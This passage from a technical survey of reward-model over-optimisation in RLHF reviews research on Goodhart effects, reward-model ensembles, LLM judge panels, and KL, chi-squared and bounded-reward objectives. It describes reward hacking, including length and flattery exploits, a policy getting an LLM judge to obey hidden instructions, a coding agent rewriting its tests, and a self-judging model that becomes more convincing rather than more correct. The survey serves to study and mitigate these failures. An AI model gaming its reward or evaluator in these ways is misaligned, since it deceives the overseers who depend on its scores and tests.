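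Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down for adversarial policies. The laws describe policies that find the reward model's mistakes by trial and error, with gold reward changing smoothly during this process. A policy that could reason about the reward model might suddenly find a serious mistake. A curve fitted to weaker policies, or to the start of a run, would then predict gold reward poorly.

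### One hypothesis for all four

A 2026 survey sorts these failures by what the policy exploits. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish four levels:

- surface features, such as length or flattery
- shortcuts in reasoning, such as an invented argument that earns the same score as a valid proof
- weaknesses of the evaluator, such as an LLM judge that obeys instructions hidden in an answer
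- the environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it has to pass

The survey's Proxy Compression Hypothesis traces all of these failures to one cause. A reward model compresses many human aims into a single score, so good and bad responses can receive the same score. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring responses are easiest to produce. Repeated rounds of training can also leave the policy and the evaluator with the same blind spots.

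The survey fits existing results into the scheme but does not test whether compression causes them, so this remains a hypothesis. Wahi points out that compression need not do harm, since a single number can rank every response correctly. The experiments on length and on mislabelled data do show that particular flaws in a reward model can make a policy worse. However, none of these papers measures how much each of the four Goodhart effects contributes to an observed fall in gold reward, so the claim that extremal effects dominate is still a conjecture. The survey's claim that policies move from the first level to the last as they become more capable is also a conjecture.

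### Why high test accuracy is little protection

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the better response in held-out comparisons. This test gives little weight to rare responses, but optimisation can make them common.

Imagine a prompt with 10,000 possible responses, all equally likely. The reward model scores 9,990 of them perfectly, and their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 10 are worthless, but the reward model gives each of them 1.2. On random pairs, this reward model is right 99.8% of the time. Best-of-n gives the following results:

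| n | Chance of picking a worthless response | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.20 | 0.01 |

True quality peaks at n = 31 and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. The optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective would give a worthless response 7% of the time at β = 0.1, 52% at β = 0.05 and 99.9% at β = 0.02.

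Pang and colleagues produced a similar collapse in a real training run. They trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids, using a reward model that had learned from a million labelled examples. Only 500 of the examples (0.05%) were mislabelled. These were invalid grids marked as valid, all ending in the digit 7, and no other example ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test data. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. By contrast, a model trained only to imitate the examples marked as valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. The experiment was designed to fail, since the mislabelled grids shared one simple pattern and nothing in the data contradicted it.

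Errors at the top of the scale matter most because the ideal policy's formula weights responses exponentially by score. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case with proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the starting policy's responses makes up 63% of the ideal policy's output, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%. When the proxy reversed the order of only the best responses, the win rate looked acceptable at small KL distances but collapsed at larger ones. The win rate came close to the optimum at moderate distances when the proxy ranked only the best 10% correctly. The analysis assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it leaves out the effect of features such as length on the score.

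*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the best score on RewardBench, a standard test, produced the weakest PPO policy.

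A larger or better-labelled test set of the same kind would not fully solve this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the policy worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. Their proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, correction and test data the same, yet the outcome ranges from success to harm. It shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Testing on responses from the optimised policy distinguishes these outcomes, but it requires a reliable judgement of the responses' quality.

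## Do ensembles of reward models prevent over-optimisation?

Ensembles of reward models usually delay over-optimisation and make it milder, but they don't reliably prevent it. An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. The models tend to agree on responses like those in their training data, because they learned from similar comparisons, but they may extrapolate differently to unfamiliar responses. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the scores are less reliable, and a developer can discount the reward where the models disagree without collecting new labels.

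### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k from k reward models into one reward:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Taking the mean is not conservative, because one model that badly overrates a response can still raise the average. The worst-case rule overrates a response only if every model does.

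Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.5, 3.0, 0.3 | 2.60 | 0.3 | 1.09 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.00 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks B above A. The other two rules reverse that order, though the variance penalty does so only if λ is above about 0.2. Choosing A is also risky, because B may be an excellent response that the third model scores too low. Conservative rules therefore give up some good responses to avoid bad ones.

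Now suppose that C is a poor response that all three models overrate, perhaps because they learned to give long answers high scores. Every rule picks C. The models' scores for C vary no more than their scores for A, so nothing in the scores distinguishes a shared mistake from a good response.

The worst-case rule also needs the models' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. If one model's scores for a prompt were all far below the others', that model alone would determine the ranking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Like β, the variance weight λ has to suit the spread of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

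### Results with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the initial values of the output layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most results come from proxies with 44 million.

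With best-of-n, all three rules beat the average single reward model by about 30% in final gold reward with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Gold reward never fell under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, even at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), but it fell under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline over the 3,000 steps of training, without noticeably lowering the gold reward the policy reached. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy ended up considerably worse.

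Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembling also still helped when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, which made them almost as large as the policy.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score with λ = 0.1. The penalty kept the policy away from responses the models disagreed on, but it could not have done the same for responses like C.

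### Results with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles, using reward models trained on human preferences. They tested whether the members of an ensemble need to differ in their pretraining as well as their fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

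The 25 models' accuracies on ordinary test data typically varied by about a percentage point or less. But two models with different pretraining picked different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. When one reward model chose the best of n responses, others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored its choice higher than models with different pretraining did, so reward models that share a pretrained model also seem to share mistakes.

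Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, where each ensemble averaged its members' scores, summaries chosen by the ensembles with different pretraining beat the SFT model's 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single reward model. These win rates were measured with an even larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

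In the PPO runs, the larger reward model's scores often fell late in optimisation when a single model provided the training reward, and they also fell with many of the fine-tuning ensembles. With the pretraining ensembles, they fell only when the members were the smallest size. Scores from a separate LLM judge that had not seen the preference data fell in more cases, so these results may make the ensembles look better than they are.

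The two papers also disagree about the worst-case rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it generally did worse than the alternatives, and that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Conservative rules did slightly better only on summarisation with the smaller reward models. The worst-case rule may therefore help mainly when the individual models are noisy, like the small proxies trained on mislabelled data in the other paper's experiment.

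Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all the members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the policy's outputs had drifted far from anything in the preference data, and found the same drift whether the policy trained on the ensemble or on one of its members:

- On the assistant task, about half of the policy's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.
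- On summarisation, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them less to get wrong.

The labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and optimisation greatly amplified both preferences. Their preference data contained no tendency to favour lists, but several of the reward models learned to favour them.

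The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, where small differences between models change the result, but poorly for inputs far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy towards unfamiliar responses, where all the models may extrapolate the same mistaken pattern and give similar scores, making the estimated uncertainty too low. The assumption that models disagree when their scores are unreliable therefore fails in some of the cases where a developer most needs it.

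### Weight averaging and other cheap ensembles

An ensemble of five separate reward models takes five times the memory of one, and every response needs five scores. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. It fine-tunes several reward models from a single pretrained model, using different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and sometimes starting from different checkpoints of the SFT run. Averaging each parameter across these models produces a single reward model of the original size.

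Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces a useless network. It works here because the reward models share their pretraining, which keeps their parameters close together after fine-tuning. The averaged model is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average. Models that were pretrained separately can't be combined this way, although they made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

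Averaging parameters has the advantage over averaging scores that it gives less weight to features that few fine-tuning runs learn. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each run learns to use a given feature with probability p. With many runs, averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, whereas averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that 20% of runs learn has a weight of 0.2 if the scores are averaged and 0.04 if the parameters are. This fits their finding that parameter-averaged models memorise fewer of the wrong labels when 25% of the labels are swapped. But a feature that every run learns, which may include response length, has a weight of 1 with either method.

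In summarisation experiments, a policy trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data, so the test could not detect errors in the labels. The score from a separate, larger reward model still rose and then collapsed. Averaging more models delayed the collapse, but the peak score was no higher with ten models than with six, possibly because the extra four were less accurate. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is limited because the team could run only two-member ensembles.

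Two other designs share most of the model among members. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained model and learns a small correction to its weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 parameters, or 0.4% of the original, so five sets of corrections take little memory. However, each set changes the computation inside the network, so scoring a response still takes five passes. With a shared backbone, one network processes the response once, and several small output layers each compute a score from the result. This takes hardly more memory or computation than a single reward model, but the output layers all use the same internal representation, so anything it leaves out is missing from every score.

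For an ensemble of five, the costs compare roughly as follows:

| Design | Training | Memory during RLHF | Passes per response | Can show disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | 5 pretraining and 5 fine-tuning runs | 5 models | 5 | Yes |
| Separate fine-tuning | 5 fine-tuning runs | 5 models | 5 | Yes |
| LoRA | 5 lighter fine-tuning runs | 1 model plus small corrections | 5 | Yes |
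| Shared backbone | 1 fine-tuning run | 1 model | 1 | Yes |
| Weight averaging | 5 fine-tuning runs | 1 model | 1 | No |

Ensembles that take less compute tend to have members with more in common. Weight averaging also produces only one score, so developers who use it can't penalise variance or use disagreement between members as a warning. In iterative RLHF, developers can also use reward models from earlier rounds as members, which requires no extra training.

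### How much an extra member adds

Two papers from 2026 show mathematically why shared errors limit an ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the optimal KL-penalised policy for the mean of n reward models. If the models' errors average out to zero across training runs, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the gold reward itself as n grows. The upper bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves it. In the worst case, though, the bound grows exponentially as the KL penalty β gets smaller, so heavy optimisation could require a very large ensemble.

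If the reward models share a bias, adding members instead brings the policy closer to the one a developer would get by training on the biased average. The paper proves these results but doesn't test them on real ensembles.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. For the mean of J models,

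variance of the error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

More models shrink only the second term. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, J models are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is ever worth more than two.

When Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an error correlation ρ of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because they measured true quality with another learned model, whose mistakes look like errors that the whole ensemble shares. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine LLM judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

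Their paper also proves that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Response C would score about 4 whether its true quality was 4 and the models made no error, or its true quality was 0 and they shared an error of 4. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a test with a known answer. Disagreement may be an unreliable guide even to the errors that models don't share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving that found only a weak relationship between a reward-model ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its actual error.

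Afrin and Shihab compared the rules by having five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The worst-case and variance-aware rules reached 10.8% and the best single model 7.5%, but the test was too small to separate any of these from the mean. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. The full ensemble's success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for the single models. The answers came from a model that was right only 3% of the time, so the ranking of the rules could well differ with a stronger model.

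### Ensembles of LLM judges and rubrics

Judges from different companies have different pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) still found over-optimisation with such a panel. The policy trained on mathematics problems, and its reward was the average verdict of four language models: the policy's own model and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward continued to rise.

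A stricter rule, accepting an answer only if every judge accepts it, did no better in Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. This is the worst-case rule for yes-or-no verdicts. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, assess the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 44% before training to 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs.

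Correlation between the judges' mistakes only partly explains why the panel accepted so many wrong answers. In the mildest of the three runs, the panel accepted 55% of them. If the judges had made mistakes independently, at the same individual rates, the panel would still have accepted 47%. The larger problem was that each judge, including two that were not used in training, accepted most of the wrong answers on its own.

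When the panel supplied the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which had supplied no reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning step by step. When the policy could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy was only about 9 percentage points.

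A rubric resembles an ensemble because it averages scores across many criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can have very unequal influence, because a judge gives more extreme scores on some criteria than on others. Rescaling the criteria to equalise their influence made the rankings worse, but capping each criterion's contribution improved them and produced a better policy on a writing benchmark. A cap limits what a policy can gain from a single criterion, which Rubric Dropout is meant to do by omitting criteria at random. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a cap delays the fall in true quality, and it would not help with a mistake that the judge makes on every criterion.

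Changing how a single judge reached its verdict did work in Zhou's experiments. A judge told to recompute the answer before deciding still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but one that had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's accepted only 1.2%. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. With this verdict as the training reward, it accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers Zhou checked across three runs. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to match exactly, so it doesn't yet extend to summaries or advice, where developers rely on reward models most.

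## How much do KL penalties and other conservative objectives help?

A conservative objective limits how much a policy can gain from scores that may be wrong. Such objectives usually reduce the damage from training too long, but there is little evidence that they raise the best quality a policy reaches during training. Findings on the KL penalty, the most common of these objectives, seem at first to conflict.

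### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different sizes, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward followed the same curve against KL distance in every run. A larger penalty only made the run settle at a smaller distance, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given distance, but gold reward did not measurably improve. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO.

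A simple model shows why a penalty can act like a stopping point. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1 point for each unit of d, the square root of the KL distance. The penalised objective is then d − β·d², which is highest at d = 1/(2β). Combining this with the invented reinforcement-learning curve used earlier (a = 1, b = 0.3), on which gold reward peaks at 3.1, gives:

| β | KL distance where the run settles (nats) | Gold reward there |
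|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 2.0 |

Halving β quadruples the distance. To pick the best β in this model, a developer needs to know roughly where gold reward peaks, just as they would to stop an unpenalised run at the right time.

Other researchers have found that the KL penalty helps. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the KL coefficient in a PPO run from 0.01 to 0.1. The proxy reward fell and the win rate against the SFT model improved. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model as gold and a smaller one as the proxy. Without any penalty, the gold reward ended at 9.2, below the SFT model's 16.4. With the best KL coefficient, it ended at 16.8.

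These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding. The experiments compared policies at the end of training, when an unpenalised run may be well past its peak, so anything that held the policy back would appear to help. A penalty is still useful to a developer who can't check quality often, because the policy settles instead of continuing to collapse. It can also make training more stable, which was one of Stiennon and colleagues' reasons for using it.

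PPO also restrains the policy by limiting the size of each update. Gao and colleagues found that this indirect restraint seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

### A small KL distance can hide a large change

Suppose the SFT model gives a certain worthless response once in 10,000 answers. The reward model wrongly scores it 50, while the other responses average 0. Now take a policy that gives this response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the SFT model. Its KL distance is

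0.1 · log(0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.9999) ≈ 0.6 nats.

This is slightly less than the KL distance of best-of-4, yet a tenth of the policy's answers are now worthless. The average proxy score has risen by about 5 points, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts only 0.06, so the penalised objective strongly favours the change. KL distance gives little protection here because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The worthless response has become 1,000 times as likely, but log 1,000 is only 6.9, and that is multiplied by the one-tenth of answers it applies to.

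Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with some reward models a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero. This happens when the scores of the starting policy's responses have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

The proof raises the chance of a score above some high threshold t to c/t. Since a fraction c/t of responses now score at least t, the average score rises by about c or more. If F(t) was the original chance, the cost in KL is roughly

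(c/t) · log( c / (t·F(t)) ).

With c = 1 and a heavy tail such as F(t) = 1/t³, the policy at t = 100 has to raise the chance of a score above 100 from one in a million to 1%. This adds about 1.5 points to the average score and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At t = 10,000, the same gain requires only 0.002 nats. With a light tail such as F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 1 point requires about 1 nat at either threshold, so aiming for rarer responses doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed.

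If true quality has a light tail, a policy close to the SFT model in KL distance can't be much better than it. Such a policy can still have an enormous proxy reward with no gain in true quality, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL distance would grow together.

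The paper also has a more encouraging result for errors with light tails. If they are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. For example, if the reward model makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on excellent ones, the highest scores can all go to mediocre responses, even when the errors have light tails and average out to zero at every level of quality.

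To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

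Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely for these models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that errors are light-tailed. But if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao and colleagues should not have seen gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the responses a reward model most overrates tend to be bad. A KL penalty may not protect against such errors, even if they are light-tailed.

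### Chi-squared penalties

A stronger penalty uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = the average, over the trained policy's responses, of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1.

χ² is about 100 for the policy that gives the worthless response 10% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 10 points, twice the false gain of 5.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to prefer chi-squared, which it defines as half the value above. A reward model learns from the SFT model's responses, and chi-squared, unlike KL distance, limits how much larger the reward model's errors can be on the trained policy's responses. If its typical error on the SFT model's responses is ε, its average error on the trained policy's responses is at most about ε · √(1 + χ²), which in the example allows errors ten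 times as large.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned a similar idea into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's responses, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward there. Then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The formula suggests penalising the square root of χ² with a coefficient of σ_proxy · √(1 − r²), so a more accurate reward model needs a smaller penalty. Suppose that in the example the reward model scores every response correctly except the worthless one, and the other scores have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then about 0.89 and the coefficient is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5 · √100 = 5 points, which cancels the false gain. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward is guaranteed to be higher than at the start, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that a policy can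 improve.

The measured benefit of these penalties in RLHF is small. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a median gold reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty and 16.37 for the SFT model. The chi-squared results also varied less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.27 for KL.

The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could give individual doses close to the starting policy's and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, because small differences accumulated. Policies trained with a penalty on changes in their choice of action did no better than the starting policy, while those trained with a penalty on changes in how often they reached each situation had losses about a third lower. The two penalties are equivalent for a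 chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

Huang and colleagues built chi-squared into DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π₀) in the DPO loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, this caps the ideal policy at making any response 11 times as likely as under the SFT model. With a KL penalty alone, the cap is about 22,000. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline:

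| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much more forgiving of a small β or a long run, but it still declined after four passes at the larger β. The best results of the two methods differ by less than the noise. A developer using DPO with a β of 0.05 could have done about as well by stopping after one pass.

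*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy to do well under the least favourable of all possible true rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy. The resulting objective resembles Laidlaw and colleagues', but the relative weight of the penalty is √(1 − r²)/r, which rises steeply when the correlation is low. For standardised scores, the weight is 0.48 at r = 0.9, compared with 0.44 in Laidlaw and colleagues' objective, and 2.3 at r = 0.4, compared with 0.9. Across five environments, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues'. The developer has to choose r in advance, and the guarantee holds only if the true reward has that correlation with the proxy.

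### An SFT loss as pessimism

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a policy could minimise the DPO loss while almost always giving C, which nobody had judged. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, address this problem by continuing to train the policy to imitate good responses:

total loss = DPO loss + η · β · SFT loss,

where η sets the strength of the imitation. With an SFT loss on the preferred responses, a policy that gives C no longer minimises the total, because it assigns less probability to the responses that labellers preferred.

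The justification comes from a game against an adversary who chooses the reward model. The adversary has to fit the labellers' choices reasonably well, but otherwise scores the policy's responses as low as possible relative to baseline responses. The comparisons provide no information about C, so the adversary can give it a terrible score without fitting the data any worse. A policy that does well against this adversary has to rely on responses the data support. Liu, Lu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best policy in this game is the one that minimises the combined loss.

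Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the trained policy comes close to any policy whose responses the preference data cover well, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But the proof that the simple loss solves the game needs a convexity condition on the set of possible reward models. Huang and colleagues argue that language models don't meet such a condition, and constructed a case in which adding an SFT loss to DPO fails when the condition doesn't hold. Liu, Lu and colleagues still outperformed DPO on two standard chat benchmarks with 7-billion-parameter models, so the method can help even where the theory may not apply.

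Imitation can also hold the policy back, because the SFT loss pulls it towards the responses in the dataset even when it could write better ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model pessimistic, training it to give low scores to a policy's best-of-n responses while still predicting the labellers' choices.

### Holding each score below its useful limit

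Some developers train a policy on the sum of several scores, such as one for fluency and another for relevance. The policy can then raise the total by pushing one score far past the point where it still reflects quality. Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a limit for each score and adjusts the weights during training so that the policy reaches each limit but gains nothing by exceeding it.

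*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the limit for a single learned reward model. The developer trains policies with PPO and no KL penalty, plots their proxy scores against gold scores, and notes the proxy score beyond which the gold score stops improving. The developer repeats this over several runs and uses the most cautious value as the limit.

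The method therefore needs gold scores from runs that have already over-optimised. Collecting them may be worthwhile if a developer plans to train many policies against one reward model. It is much less worthwhile in iterative RLHF, because each new reward model has its own zero point and spread, so the developer would have to find the limit again in every round.

### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward removes most of the incentive to chase extreme scores. Fu and colleagues use

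reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref is the score of an SFT response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. Going from a lead of 0 to a lead of 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

The bounded reward is almost exactly 1 for the worthless response that scores 50 and about 0.5 for a typical response. Giving the worthless response 10% of the time therefore raises the average reward by 0.05 instead of 5. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty of 0.06 is now larger than that gain. With the much smaller β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main comparison, the penalty would be only 0.003, so the change would still increase the reward after the penalty.

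That comparison used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained with PPO for one pass through the prompts. On a standard chat benchmark that adjusts for response length, the policy trained on the raw score collapsed, beating the SFT model 0.1% of the time. The policy trained on the bounded reward won 70.8% of the time. Rescaling the score by its running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, and averaging the weights of five reward models gave 60.7%. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its mean gave 0%, perhaps because the limits rose with the policy's scores.

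A developer who picks the best checkpoint would gain less than the contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% suggests, because those figures compare final policies. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the bounded reward had a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer during training. Part of the benefit may also come from a stronger KL penalty, since squeezing the scores into a range of 0 to 1 increases the penalty's weight relative to the reward at the same coefficient.

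Another part of the benefit seems to come from more stable training. Large rewards make it hard for PPO's value network to predict returns, and unstable predictions lead to overly aggressive updates. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value network. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't collapse even when trained on the raw score.

Bounding the reward can also discard information. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, an agent that trades shares would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell at the bottom of the scale. For a chatbot, a bounded reward gives little incentive to turn a good answer into an excellent one.

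### The price of caution

Every one of these methods has a setting that depends on something the developer may not know:

| Method | Setting | What the best value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β | Where gold reward peaks, and the spread of the scores |
| Chi-squared penalty | Coefficient, or assumed correlation | How well proxy and gold reward agree on the SFT model's responses |
| SFT loss | Its weight and the responses to imitate | How well the data cover good responses |
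| Constrained RLHF | A limit for each score | Gold scores from earlier runs |
| Bounded reward | How quickly the reward levels off | The score at which the reward model becomes unreliable |

The correlation for a chi-squared penalty is the easiest of these to estimate, because a developer can measure it before training by having people rate a sample of the SFT model's responses. The others depend at least partly on how the reward model scores responses the policy has not yet produced.

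An overly conservative objective gives up real improvement, as happened when Coste and colleagues made the KL penalty strong enough to prevent any decline with a single reward model. The square-root limit in Aouad and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of the loss. Allowing half the KL distance that the data could support lowers the greatest possible gain in gold reward by 29%, and allowing a quarter lowers it by 50%.

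Huang and colleagues' analysis of χPO separates the cost of caution from the cost of over-optimisation. Let C be 1 + χ² for some good policy that the developer would like to match, and let ε again be the reward model's typical error on the SFT model's responses. Leaving out constants, the trained policy falls short of the good one by at most

ε · √C + β · C + ε²/β.

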